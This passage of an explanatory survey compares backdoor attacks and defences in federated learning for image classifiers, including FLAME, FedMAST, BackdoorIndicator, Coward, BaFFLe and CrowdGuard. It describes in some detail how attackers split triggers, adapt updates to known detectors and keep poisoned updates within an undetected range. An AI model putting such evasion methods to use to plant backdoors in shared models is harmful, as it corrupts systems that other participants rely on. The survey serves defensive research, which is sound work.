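Dao and colleagues also tested filters. FLAME, which groups similar updates and then applies clipping and noise, caught only 7% of the malicious updates in the rare-input attack on photographs, and the backdoor succeeded 58.0% of the time. Multi-Krum caught 83.5% and reduced the success rate to 35.4%, although they had told it how many updates in each round were malicious. (Their text puts the figure below 20%, which contradicts their own table.)

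### Honest participants with unusual planes

Correctly labelled rare examples weaken the backdoor, so a server should include updates from participants who have them, but a filter that rejects unusual updates tends to exclude them. When Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest pictures between the attacker and ten honest participants, Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of the honest ones were in the same round.

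In a second test, they divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 participants, about 556 images each. One honest participant also had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum kept out the attacker but rejected this participant too, and the shared model did badly on WOW planes. With no defence, the model learned both the WOW planes and the backdoor. Wang and colleagues measured fairness by dividing the model's lowest accuracy on any participant's data by its highest:

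$$\text{AP ratio} = \frac{p_{\min}}{p_{\max}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model works equally well for every participant. If it got 80% of ordinary images right but no WOW planes, its accuracy on the unusual participant's data would be about 39%, and the ratio would be 0.49.

Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness and fairness conflict. Krum makes the conflict look particularly severe, because it keeps only one update per round and so ignores most ordinary participants as well. But *FedPCA* (2025) gives a more general reason to expect a conflict. Participants with rare data and participants with wrong labels both have higher loss, so giving high-loss participants more weight amplifies the wrong labels, and giving them less weight neglects the rare data.

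Methods designed for fairness can make detection even harder. One multiplies a participant's update by a power of its loss, so that the model improves most for the participants it serves worst. With a power of 1, a participant with three times the loss of another gets three times the multiplier. *FUSE* (2026) notes that the size of an update then no longer separates honest participants from malicious ones, and has the server screen participants using a small trusted set of labelled examples. This may work well for common data, but a trusted set with no unusual planes seems unlikely to show that a participant who has them is honest.

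However, a defence can also help a minority that an attack would otherwise harm. In *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), an attack on a plain average reduced the F1 score for a minority class to 0.030. (F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Robust aggregation raised it to 0.393, compared with 0.722 with no attack. But a minority class has examples in the test set, so this result is little evidence about participants whose data are missing from it.

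### How many honest participants do newer filters reject?

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often defences reject honest participants, using 20 participants, 4 of them malicious, and heterogeneous data. FLAME rejected about 32% of the honest participants, or 5 out of 16, and a filter called Snowball rejected 87.6%, or 14 out of 16. Both caught nearly all the attackers but made the model less accurate. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 90.05% with plain averaging, 83.30% with FLAME and 54.86% with Snowball.

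Their own method, FedSurrogate, first finds the layers in which participants' updates differ most and groups participants by those layers alone. It then checks suspects again by comparing their updates with the general direction of training over several rounds, so that an honest participant is not flagged for one odd update. If a participant fails this check, FedSurrogate replaces only the suspicious layers with those of a similar trusted participant. It wrongly flagged 1.1–9.1% of honest participants, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.65%. However, the triggers were all small patches of pixels. With a rare-input trigger, the suspicious layers might be the same ones that store an honest participant's unusual knowledge.

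*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did test rare inputs on heterogeneous data, against an attacker who keeps the returned model close to the shared one. The server exaggerates the differences between updates by raising each entry to a power. For example, entries of 0.8 and 0.2 differ by a factor of 4, but their squares differ by a factor of 16. The power is higher when the updates are similar and lower when they vary widely, to avoid rejecting honest participants with unusual data. The server then averages a few of the most typical updates and keeps a fixed number of updates, choosing those closest to that average.

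| Defence | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on digits |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 63.65% | 88.37% |
| Multi-Krum | 56.71% | 29.97% |
| Clipping and noise | 15.75% | 85.02% |
| Scope, an earlier method with a fixed power | 5.12% | 16.12% |
| FAROS | 2.67% | 3.78% |

These are among the best results against rare inputs, but the exact figures are uncertain. The paper's text instead gives 4.67% and 5.78% for FAROS, and 6.12% for Scope on digits. With those figures, FAROS's advantage over Scope on digits would shrink from about 12 percentage points to a third of a point. FAROS's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.87%, compared with 88.17% for the plain average. Hu and colleagues do not report how many honest participants FAROS rejected. Because it keeps only the most typical updates, it could well have excluded honest participants with unusual planes.

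## Comparing participants' updates: the trigger split among several attackers

FLAME, FedSurrogate and similar filters look for attackers by comparing the updates in a round with one another. The distributed backdoor attack, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, seems well suited to defeating such comparisons. Several attackers divide a trigger among themselves, and each trains on only one piece of it. The averaged model responds to the whole trigger, even though no single update reflects all of it.

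### A trigger in four pieces

In the usual version for small photographs, the trigger is four short horizontal bars of six pixels each, close together in one corner. Each of four attackers adds one bar to some of its training images and gives those images the label the attackers have chosen. According to the review *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), Xie and colleagues reported that splitting the trigger this way worked better, lasted longer and was harder to detect than having one attacker use the whole trigger. The attack has since become a standard test for new defences.

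Splitting the trigger among several attackers could make detection harder in two ways. Each attacker's training images contain only a quarter of the trigger's pixels, so each update might look more ordinary. The attackers' updates may also resemble one another, and a detector that treats the largest group of similar updates as honest works only if the honest group is larger.

### Comparing directions

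FLAME relies mainly on direction. With the settings that Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) used in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, the server does the following in each round:

1. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity.
2. It looks for a group of updates with similar directions that contains more than half of the updates in the round, and discards the rest.
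3. It clips the remaining updates to the median size of all the updates in the round and averages them.
4. It adds a little random noise to every parameter.

In a round of ten participants, the group needs at least six updates. If four of the ten are attackers, the group can exclude them all only if it contains all six honest updates. If one honest participant's unusual data puts its update outside the group, at least one attacker's update must be in it.

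An honest majority among all participants does not guarantee one in every round. Suppose 30 of 100 participants are malicious and the server draws ten at random each round. In about 14% of rounds, it will draw at least five attackers, leaving too few honest updates to form a group of six.

AlignIns (2025), described in *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025), checks the direction of each update in two ways. The server first measures how well the update's overall direction aligns with the current shared model. It then counts how many of the update's largest entries have the same sign as most participants' entries for those parameters. If 80 of the 100 largest entries match the majority sign, the score is 0.8. The server discards updates whose scores on either check are far from the median, and clips the others. The sign check can catch an update that points in an ordinary direction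 overall but changes some important parameters the wrong way. AlignIns needs an honest majority because attackers who outnumbered the honest participants would determine both the majority signs and the median.

DeepSight tries to infer what kind of data an update came from. This is possible because the last layer of a classifier usually has a separate set of weights for each label. Training on a picture of a truck pushes the weights for "truck" one way and the weights for the other labels the other way, so training on many trucks leaves a lopsided pattern in the update. DeepSight looks for such patterns in the returned models and groups similar models together. It makes the common assumption that attackers are a minority. But lopsided labels are weak evidence of an attack when data are heterogeneous, since an honest participant may have many pictures of trucks.

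### Looking only at some layers

A backdoor may change only a small part of the network, and comparing whole updates can hide this. Suppose two updates with equal norms are identical except in one layer, where they point in exactly opposite directions. If that layer accounts for 1% of each update's squared norm, their cosine similarity is −1 within the layer but 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 overall, so the whole updates look almost identical.

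This is why FedSurrogate starts by choosing layers. For each layer $\ell$, the server computes the average cosine distance between all pairs of the $N$ updates:

$$d_\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos(u_i^\ell,u_j^\ell)\right)$$

It divides each result by the median over all layers and keeps the five layers with the highest values. For example, if a layer's average distance is 0.9 and the median is 0.6, its value is 1.5. The server provisionally trusts the largest group of participants with similar updates in these five layers. This group must contain more than half of all participants. Abacha and colleagues state that they assume an honest majority.

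FedSurrogate's second check rescues honest participants from among the suspects and also looks for attackers in the trusted group. (The paper describes high scores on this check as a sign of honesty, but its rules do the opposite, demoting participants with very high scores and rescuing those with low ones.) When averaging, the server gives rescued participants 0.7 of the normal weight and gives 0.3 to those whose suspicious layers it replaces.

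FedSurrogate caught 99.5% of malicious updates in the distributed attack on CIFAR-10, wrongly flagged 5.2% of honest ones, and kept the attack success rate at 1.66%. However, the attack was not very strong in this test, succeeding only 46.42% of the time with plain averaging.

### FedMAST: several signals at once

An attacker can try to suppress any one signal that a detector uses. Subramanian and colleagues designed FedMAST on the assumption that doing so tends to leave traces elsewhere. The server computes 22 measurements for each update, including its size, its direction, and how much of the change is in the last layers. It converts each measurement $x$ to a score that shows how unusual it is in the round:

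$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance of the participants' values from their median. If five updates have sizes 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 6.0, the median is 2.0 and the MAD is 0.2, so the largest update gets a score of about 13.5. The mean and standard deviation would be less useful here because the large update inflates both.

FedMAST then carries out three main checks:

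- How unusual is the update compared with others in the same round? The measurements fall into five families. In each, the server averages the two most extreme scores, and it uses the highest of the five averages.
- Do certain pairs of measurements look unusual together? For a pair with scores $z_a$ and $z_b$, the server computes $\sqrt{z_a^2+z_b^2}$. One pair combines an update's distance from the historical baseline with the size of its change in a late layer, to catch an attacker who keeps the whole update ordinary by concentrating the change there.
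- How unusual is the update compared with those that the server accepted in the past?

Each check has its own threshold, based on the median and MAD of the participants' scores. The server flags an update that fails at least two of the three.

A fourth check tracks each participant over time and can lead to rejection by itself. It uses the singular values of an update's weight matrices, which show whether the change is concentrated in a few directions or spread over many. The update's score is positive if the change is more evenly spread than usual and negative if it is more concentrated. Each time a participant submits an update, its running score becomes 0.7 times the previous running score plus 0.3 times the new update's score. Honest participants' deviations in both directions tend to cancel out, while an attacker who deviates slightly in the same direction every time keeps a high score.

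This check starts after a participant has appeared five times and flags those whose scores are above both the 85th percentile and 0.5. It can therefore flag up to about 15% of eligible participants even when nobody is attacking. It also requires the server to recognise returning participants, so an attacker who keeps changing identity might avoid it. Subramanian and colleagues leave that case to future work.

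If a round looks suspicious, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the updates it has accepted instead of their average. It also keeps that round's updates out of its history so an attacker cannot gradually change what counts as normal.

FedMAST depends on an honest majority for its medians, although its history gives it some protection when one round goes wrong. Subramanian and colleagues tested it with up to five attackers among the ten participants in a round. They used an attack called LGA, which aligns each layer of a malicious update with the honest direction. The attack success rate was 1.27% with one attacker, 3.14% with three and 8.15% with five.

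### FedMAST's results

Across six attacks, including the distributed one, Subramanian and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 1.51% and main-task accuracy of 94.84% over full runs of 200 rounds. They developed FedMAST themselves, so these are not independent results. The tests used CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten of them in each round. In the distributed attack, all four attackers took part together:

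| Defence | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates rejected | Attack success, last 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignIns | 18.88% | 54.00% | 90.17% |
| FLAME | 15.75% | 18.08% | 89.52% |
| FedMAST | 0.00% | 4.23% | 0.93% |

FedMAST's main tests began with a history of 50 rounds without attacks, which a real server might not have. In a separate test without this history, an attacker was active from the start, and the server accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds. Attack success reached about 20%, but FedMAST rejected all 98 malicious updates after that. This result is encouraging, although the test covered only one kind of attack.

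The several signals also provided less redundancy than their number suggests. Against LGA, each of the three main checks caught less than 2% of the malicious updates, while the check over time caught 89%. Without that last check, attack success rose from 1.18% to 24.14% during the attack. An attacker who also evaded this check might do much better, and Subramanian and colleagues have not yet tested one who targets it directly.

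FedMAST also wrongly rejected some honest participants far more often than others. Over the six experiments, five sets of participants' data made up 6.5% of honest appearances but 33.2% of wrongful rejections, and FedMAST rejected updates from them 69.2% of the time. Main-task accuracy hardly reflects this, and it isn't directly comparable across papers. FedMAST's 94.84% came from a network with only about 0.27 million parameters, yet it is higher than the 90.05% that Abacha and colleagues got from plain averaging with a larger network of the same family.

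### More attackers or smaller pieces?

The original case for splitting the trigger had a flaw that later papers repeated. Xie and colleagues compared one attacker who had the whole trigger with four who each had a piece of it. The four sent more malicious updates, so their success might have had nothing to do with splitting the trigger. Lian and colleagues examined 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found none that had the same attackers use both a split trigger and a whole one.

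They then ran the missing comparison, in 875 paired runs. (Of the 510 runs in the main experiment, 20 did not finish.) The basic design had three versions:

| Version | Malicious participants | Trigger in each one's training images |
|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker | 1 | All four bars |
| Whole trigger | 4 | All four bars |
| Split trigger | 4 | One bar each |

Within each comparison, the participants, their data and the order in which the server selected them stayed the same, so the difference between the lone attacker and the whole-trigger version is the effect of adding attackers, and that between the whole-trigger and split-trigger versions is the effect of splitting the trigger.

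Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every comparison, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. The largest gains came from tests with 14 attackers. With four, the highest average gain in the main experiment was 64.6 points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points. In a partial replication of one of the original experiments, one attacker who took part four times did nearly as well as four attackers who took part once each.

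The range for splitting covers only comparisons in which training was tuned equally for the split and whole triggers, because unequal tuning can make splitting look much less effective than it is. In their main experiment, Lian and colleagues chose the amount of local training to suit the whole trigger, and the split trigger fell up to 56.1 points behind on two small networks. When they used the best setting for each, the split trigger did slightly better on those networks.

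The position of the bars also mattered. On one CIFAR-10 network, the split trigger was 5.7 points behind the whole one at the end of the attack when the bars were close together, as in the original attack, but 5.8 points ahead when they were at the four corners of the image. Lian and colleagues added the corner tests after seeing the main results, so these tests are exploratory, and each version had only five paired runs. They tested only pixel patches in images, so a trigger made of several words might behave differently.

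Dao and colleagues had already found the distributed attack weak when the server chose participants at random. In their BackFed benchmark, with plain averaging and the same number of trigger pixels for both attacks, it succeeded 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% when every attacker used the whole trigger. On handwriting, the figures were 0.2% and 65.2%. Dao and colleagues attribute the difference from the original results to timing, since Xie and colleagues had all the attackers take part in the same rounds. The attack became stronger when Dao and colleagues imposed similar conditions.

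Splitting the trigger did not make malicious updates harder to filter in tests by Lian and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, FLAME accepted 21.8% of malicious updates trained on the whole trigger and 16.6% of those trained on pieces. The whole-trigger attack succeeded 27.7% of the time, and the split-trigger attack 8.8%. The main reason to worry about a distributed attack is therefore that it involves several attackers.

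### A split trigger becomes several triggers

Lian and colleagues also tested which parts of the trigger the models had learned. Four pieces can appear in 15 different combinations, from a single bar to all four, and they measured the attack success rate for each. A useful summary is the ratio

$$r = \frac{\text{success rate with the best single piece}}{\text{success rate with the full trigger}}$$

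The median of $r$ was 86% for models trained on pieces and 19% for models trained on the whole trigger. If the full trigger worked 90% of the time in both kinds of model, the best single bar would work about 77% of the time in the first kind and 17% in the second. In 19 of the 60 models trained on pieces, one bar alone succeeded at least 80% of the time.

This makes sense because each attacker's images pair a different bar with the target label, and nothing in them requires all four bars to be present. None of the models passed Lian and colleagues' strict test for a trigger that works only as a whole, which required at least 80% success with all four bars and at most 20% with any smaller combination.

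No attacker trained with the full trigger, so testing a defence only on that trigger doesn't show how it handles the parts they did train with. A repair might stop the model from responding to the four bars together but leave it responding to one of them. A filter that searched incoming images for the full 24-pixel pattern would miss an image with a single six-pixel bar, which could be enough to activate the backdoor.

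In practice, the full trigger is often a reasonable guide, because it usually works at least as well as its best piece. Lian and colleagues looked for a repair that removed the full trigger but left a working piece, and found none. Neural Cleanse, a repair that searches a finished model for triggers, suppressed the pieces as well. Researchers could easily test the pieces directly, but they rarely do. Lian and colleagues looked at 15 papers that used the distributed attack to test defences or as a comparison for new attacks, and none reported results for single pieces.

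Subramanian and colleagues also tested FedMAST only on the full trigger, not on its separate pieces. This omission probably matters less than it would for a defence that lets some malicious updates through. FedMAST accepted no updates from the distributed attackers, so the model had little opportunity to learn any of the pieces.

### One filter, four different results

Four groups tested FLAME against the distributed attack on CIFAR-10, and their results range from almost complete protection to almost none:

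| Test | Attackers | Malicious updates caught | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abacha and colleagues | 4 of 20, in every round | 99.8% | 2.1% |
| Lian and colleagues | 4 of 100, with 10 participants drawn per round | 83.4% | 8.8% |
| Dao and colleagues | 10 of 100, with 10 participants drawn per round | 35.6% | 49.6% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 4 of the 10 in every round | 84.3% | 89.5% |

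The tests differ in many other details, including the network, the amount of poisoned data and the rounds over which the researchers measured success, but two of the results are still useful to compare. FLAME caught nearly the same share of malicious updates in the tests by Lian and colleagues as in those by Subramanian and colleagues, but the attack succeeded about ten times as often in Subramanian and colleagues' tests.

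The likely reason is the number of malicious updates. With four attackers among 100 participants, ten of whom take part in each round, the server receives an average of 0.4 malicious updates per round, or 80 over 200 rounds. FLAME would let about 13 of them through. With four attackers in every round, the server receives 800 and FLAME lets 126 through. A detection rate is therefore weak evidence of a model's safety unless the paper also reports how many malicious updates the server received.

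In the test by Dao and colleagues, FLAME did worse than plain averaging with no defence, under which the attack succeeded 37.8% of the time. Only 11.7% of the updates FLAME flagged were malicious. If a round has one malicious update among ten and the server discards four honest ones, the malicious update's share of the average rises from a tenth to a sixth. DeepSight caught only 16.6% of the malicious updates, even fewer than FLAME, but the attack succeeded against it only 24.3% of the time.

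Abacha and colleagues found that AlignIns was also inconsistent against the distributed attack. It caught every malicious update on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, but only 37.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, where the attack succeeded 95.0% of the time. They suggest that honest updates vary more when there are many classes, which makes a tight group of malicious updates easier to spot.

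### Attackers who know the detector

In all these comparisons, the distributed attackers follow a fixed plan and do not react to the filter. Fenaux and colleagues instead assume an attacker that knows which defence the server uses, knows its settings, and sees every honest update before sending its own. No ordinary participant would know this much. Fenaux and colleagues chose this assumption, as cryptographers do, because a defence that survives such a strong attacker should also survive weaker ones.

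Their theory orders attacks by how far malicious updates are from honest ones on average, a distance they call $\delta$. Outlier detection and robust aggregation work well when $\delta$ is large. Methods that remove a backdoor afterwards, for example by training the shared model a little more on clean data, work well when $\delta$ is small. Suppose a detector stops every attack with $\delta$ above $\delta_1$, and a removal method erases every backdoor with $\delta$ below $\delta_2$. If $\delta_2$ is smaller than $\delta_1$, an attacker can evade both defences by keeping $\delta$ between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$. Otherwise, there is no gap to exploit.

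All three of FLAME's mechanisms limit conspicuous attacks, so by this account it is vulnerable to a group of attackers who each deviate only slightly. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants, two malicious participants achieved 55.6% attack success against FLAME, and eight achieved 98.3%. A single attacker achieved 97.3% against Krum. Fenaux and colleagues also designed an attack on AlignIns but did not run it. They expect it to work because AlignIns relies on principles similar to those of the detectors they defeated.

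Fenaux and colleagues' own defence combines a detector such as FLAME with careful retraining on clean data, and they report that its three best versions withstood every attack they tried. In the main tests, the server had 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the training data. Dao and colleagues criticise other defences for assuming that the server has clean data, because this conflicts with the privacy that federated learning is supposed to offer. Fenaux and colleagues suggest using public data or data from volunteers, which would avoid the privacy problem but might not contain the rare inputs that an attacker would choose as triggers.

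The FedMAST paper tested an attacker with intermediate knowledge, who knew which measurements FedMAST uses and tried to keep them ordinary, but could not see the current honest updates, the thresholds or the history. FedMAST rejected every malicious update, while FLAME accepted 40.6% of them and the attack succeeded against FLAME 26.2% of the time. This test doesn't show how FedMAST would do against the all-knowing attacker that defeated FLAME with two participants.

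Other attackers adapt the trigger instead of the update. Dao and colleagues tested an attack called IBA, which uses the shared model to search for a pattern that already pushes images towards the target label. It succeeded 100% of the time against all six filters they tested, including Multi-Krum, which caught 81.8% of the malicious updates. They also found that such a pattern could work up to 60% of the time before the attacker had sent any poisoned update. Even a perfect filter could not prevent those failures, because they come from a weakness in the honest model.

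### Tests that are too easy

Weak testing is common across backdoor research. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences in another *SoK*, including work outside federated learning. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. They claim in their introduction that such tests almost never happen, which is hard to reconcile with this count. More than 73% of the papers used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

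A defence's measured performance can depend on the dataset. Abad and colleagues tested a selection of defences, and several worked well on MNIST. On ImageNet-1K, only one combined a low attack success rate with good accuracy on clean images. The others either failed to remove the backdoor or severely reduced the model's accuracy. The tests above evaluated FLAME, AlignIns, FedSurrogate and FedMAST mostly on small images, so their results may not carry over to larger models and more varied data.

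Other problems make attacks look stronger than they are. Dao and colleagues found an error in the published code for one attack that made its version of DeepSight much worse at detecting malicious updates. Another attack used pixel values that a real image could not have, and became much less effective once they corrected this. A third trained and tested the backdoor on the same data.

Many papers also leave out information needed to interpret their results. Of the 15 papers that Lian and colleagues checked, four did not report how many participants carried out the distributed attack. Eight did not say whether those participants joined every round or only when the server selected them. In the tests of FLAME, this could determine whether there were 80 malicious updates or 800.

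## Testing instead of comparing: BackdoorIndicator

Detectors that look for outlying updates usually need honest participants to be in the majority and to send broadly similar updates. *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) avoids both requirements by having the server test each returned model separately. Before sending out the shared model, the server teaches it a small, harmless extra task that serves as a marker. Honest training tends to erase the marker, while backdoor training tends to preserve it, so the server rejects models that still perform the extra task too well.

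### Why backdoor training preserves the marker

BackdoorIndicator is based on the observation that if an attacker plants two backdoors in a model, one after the other, and both lead to the same label, training the second helps the first survive. Li and Dai explain this by the way a network represents unfamiliar inputs. Images with different triggers are all unlike the ordinary training data, and the network tends to represent them in the same region of its internal space. Training the model to label triggered images as birds therefore also strengthens any earlier link between unfamiliar images and "bird".

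The server does not know the trigger, but on this account other unfamiliar data can stand in for it. For a model that sorts photographs into ten classes, a round works like this:

1. The server takes images unlike the photographs, such as handwritten characters, and gives them random labels from the ten classes, a tenth of the images to each.
2. It trains the shared model on these images and sends it out.
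3. Participants train the model on their own data and return it.
4. The server tests each returned model on the handwritten characters, one label at a time. If the model scores above a threshold, such as 95%, on any label, the server leaves that participant out of the average.

If the attacker's target is "bird", the characters that the server labelled "bird" should keep a high score while the other characters' scores fall. The marker covers every label, so the server doesn't need to know the target in advance. The label whose score stays high is probably the target.

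These networks keep running averages of their internal activity and use them to rescale that activity. Handwritten characters would distort the averages for photographs, so the server stores a separate set of averages for the marker and switches to that set for the test.

The server needs no data from the main task, but it must see each returned model, so the method does not work with ordinary secure aggregation.

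### False alarms on honest participants

Li and Dai report that BackdoorIndicator consistently outperformed the defences they compared it with. A separate group, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), later ran it in *Coward* as a baseline for a competing method. They used 100 participants, ten per round, with one attacker who started after 1,000 rounds and continued for 200. Lower values of a parameter called α made the data more heterogeneous by giving each participant a more lopsided mix of labels.

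| Data | α | BackdoorIndicator: malicious updates caught | BackdoorIndicator: honest updates flagged | FLAME: malicious updates caught | FLAME: honest updates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 97.5% | 23.0% | 99.0% | 33.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 93.0% | 31.0% | 62.0% | 37.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 95.0% | 47.0% | 97.0% | 22.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 76.0% | 43.6% | 5.0% | 32.8% |
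| Handwriting | 0.9 | 99.0% | 57.8% | 100.0% | 22.0% |
| Handwriting | 0.3 | 96.0% | 45.6% | 9.0% | 32.1% |

BackdoorIndicator kept working on heterogeneous data, where FLAME sometimes missed nearly every attack. But BackdoorIndicator also flagged many honest participants. In the worst case, it would reject about five of the nine honest participants in a round, so only about one in six flagged updates would be malicious.

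Li and colleagues blame these false alarms on the tendency of neural networks to put unfamiliar inputs confidently into some arbitrary class. Suppose the marker has 1,000 images, 100 for each label, and an honest model has forgotten it completely but calls 97% of handwritten characters "frog". The model will get about 97 of the 100 characters labelled "frog" right and almost all the others wrong, and its 97% score on that one label is enough to get it rejected. Testing every label separately means the server doesn't need to know the attacker's target, but it also means a high score on any of the ten labels can get an honest model rejected. Heterogeneity does not fully explain the false alarms, since on handwriting they were more common when the data were more alike.

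Some honest models came close to the 95% threshold or passed it even when the server had not planted a marker. Planting one made this worse, probably because the server gives similar characters different random labels. The rate of false alarms also depended on the marker images. In a test on CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator flagged 14.2% of honest updates when the marker used photographs from CIFAR-100, 24.0% when it used handwritten characters and 57.4% when it used random noise.

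Missed attacks can also do lasting damage. On CIFAR-10 with α at 0.6, the server caught 94% of malicious updates, which would let about 12 through in 200 rounds, and the backdoor succeeded 35.3% of the time. A model with no backdoor would score about 10% if a tenth of the test images belonged to the target class. Li and colleagues point out that once a backdoor has reached the shared model, the marker may help preserve it, since the effect that exposes a backdoor in a participant's model works just as well in the server's.

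BackdoorIndicator had mixed results against stealthier attacks. Neurotoxin hides a backdoor in parameters that honest training hardly uses, and BackdoorIndicator caught it 52.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 96.0% on CIFAR-100. It did better against large groups of attackers, because it tests each model separately. When 70% of participants carried out the distributed attack on CIFAR-10, it caught 98.8% of malicious updates and flagged 15.8% of honest ones, while FLAME caught 42.0% of malicious updates. Its detection rate fell to 81.3% when attackers still made up 70% of participants but had different triggers and targets.

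Li and colleagues did not include the Southwest aeroplanes in these experiments. An honest participant with many correctly labelled pictures of an unfamiliar kind of plane might also fail the test because, like an attacker, they would be teaching the model to give one label to unfamiliar images.

### A marker that backdoor training erases

Li and colleagues propose Coward, which reverses the test. They trained a model with a backdoor leading to one label, then added a second backdoor leading to another label. The first backdoor weakened much more than it did under ordinary further training. A server can therefore plant its own marker and reject models that have lost it.

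The server takes 1,000 unfamiliar images and gives each kind of image a fixed label. It adds a trigger to 200 of them and trains the model to assign these to a single class. After local training, it rejects any model that assigns fewer than 5% of the triggered images to that class. A model from an honest client needs to retain only a little of this trained response to pass. Because a high score now counts in a model's favour, confident guesses about unfamiliar images do less harm.

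In its developers' own tests, with one attacker and on the same three data sets, Coward caught 98–100% of malicious updates and flagged 1.6–9.6% of honest ones. The honest participants it flagged tended to have very lopsided data.

An attacker can try to preserve the marker by guessing its label and training on something similar. When the attacker guessed a new label every round, Coward's detection rate fell from 100% to 62.5%, but the backdoor succeeded only 22.9% of the time, compared with 91.2% without a defence. The imitation marker interfered with the attacker's own backdoor. A malicious model might also pass if the attacker's target happens to be the marker's label, since by the reasoning behind BackdoorIndicator the backdoor and the marker should then reinforce each other. The main tests did not cover this case, because the backdoor's target was class 0 and the marker's was class 8.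 A server could reduce this risk by changing the marker's label from time to time.

### BaFFLe: participants vote on the new model

Participants have varied, labelled data from the main task, which the server lacks. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) lets them use it to test the shared model after each round. Testing requires only the combined model, so the method is compatible with secure aggregation.

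The server sends the new model and a series of recently accepted ones to a random group of participants. Each of them calculates two error rates for every class, using its own data. One is the share of its images that belong to the class but that the model puts elsewhere, and the other is the share that the model wrongly puts in the class. The participant then records how much each rate changed between one model and the next:

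$$v_y = \text{err}_y(\text{old model}) - \text{err}_y(\text{new model})$$

Suppose a participant has 200 images. The old model misclassified two of them as birds, and the new one misclassifies 12. The error rate has risen from 1% to 6%, so $v_y$ is −0.05. With ten classes, each change of model produces 20 such numbers, and the participant treats them as one point in a 20-dimensional space. It checks how isolated the latest point is from earlier ones using the local outlier factor, which compares a point's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own nearest neighbours. If the new point is more isolated than recent ones were on average, the participant votes to reject the model.

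The server discards the round if at least $q$ participants vote against the model. A low $q$ lets a few liars block honest rounds, and a high one lets them protect a backdoor. Honest participants also make mistakes, because some have too little data or the wrong kind. If $m$ of the $n$ voters are malicious and a share $\rho$ of the honest ones judge correctly, $q$ must satisfy

$$m + (1-\rho)(n-m) < q \le \rho(n-m)$$

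The left side counts everyone who might vote to reject a good model, and the right side counts the honest voters who would reject a bad one. If two of ten voters are liars and $\rho$ is 0.75, a quorum of five or six works. With four liars, the left side is 5.5 and the right side is 4.5, so no quorum is safe even though most voters are honest.

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 with ten voters per round. The attacker used model replacement to make the model label cars in front of striped walls as birds, and none of the voters had such pictures. When only participants voted, with 20 earlier changes to compare against and a quorum of five, BaFFLe caught every attack and rejected about 2–3% of clean rounds. When the server tested the model alone on its own data, it also caught every attack but rejected 11–19% of clean rounds.

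Detection depended on the length of the history. On handwriting, the method missed every attack with a history of 10 but none with a history of 20. The handwriting attack changed the label of an entire class, which should be easier to notice than a backdoor with a rare trigger.

Attackers can adapt by making sure the poisoned model passes the test on their own data. This seldom worked when participants voted, because the participants' data differed from the attacker's. In the three CIFAR-10 settings, participants voting without the server missed 11.1%, 0% and 0% of adaptive attacks. But the reported rates are all multiples of one ninth, so each was probably calculated from only a few attacks.

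These results are for mildly heterogeneous data (α = 0.9). Dao and colleagues note that published tests use α values from 0.2 to 0.9, so BaFFLe's low false alarm rate is not directly comparable with rates from tests on more heterogeneous data.

BaFFLe can also only reject a whole round. If 10 of 100 participants are malicious and the server picks ten at random, about two thirds of rounds will include at least one attacker. Even a perfect detector of this kind would have to discard the honest participants' work in every round in which an attacker attacked, and it would not identify whom to exclude from later rounds.

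### CrowdGuard: looking at hidden layers

In *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022), participants test one another's models individually, so the server can remove the malicious ones and keep the rest. To keep the models private, the tests run inside secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor whose contents are hidden from the machine's owner. The server and every participant need hardware that supports enclaves, which is more realistic for hospitals than for phones.

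Each tester runs its own data through the models and examines both the final answers and the activity of neurons in the hidden layers. Rieger and colleagues argue that an attacker who leaves the answers on ordinary images unchanged cannot avoid changing the behaviour of some neurons deep in the network. The tester applies several statistical tests to these changes and removes suspicious models one at a time until no more stand out.

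Testers may lie about what they found, so the server groups their reports by similarity, in several stages, before deciding which models to exclude. This relies on attackers making up less than half of the participants, in the round and overall. The method therefore needs an honest majority, which BackdoorIndicator does not, although it needs that majority's reports to be similar rather than its updates.

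Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard detected every malicious model and accepted every benign one in a wide range of tests on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, including some with heterogeneous data. A participant took 29.5 seconds on average to check 20 models.

Their claim that a backdoor must show in the hidden layers is harder to assess. If an attacker could confine a backdoor to neurons that respond only to the trigger, like those in the road-sign models, clean images might reveal very little. Rieger and colleagues argue that hiding a backdoor in every layer would weaken it. Their attacks on CrowdGuard support this but do not rule out a better attack.

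### Watching for quiet neurons

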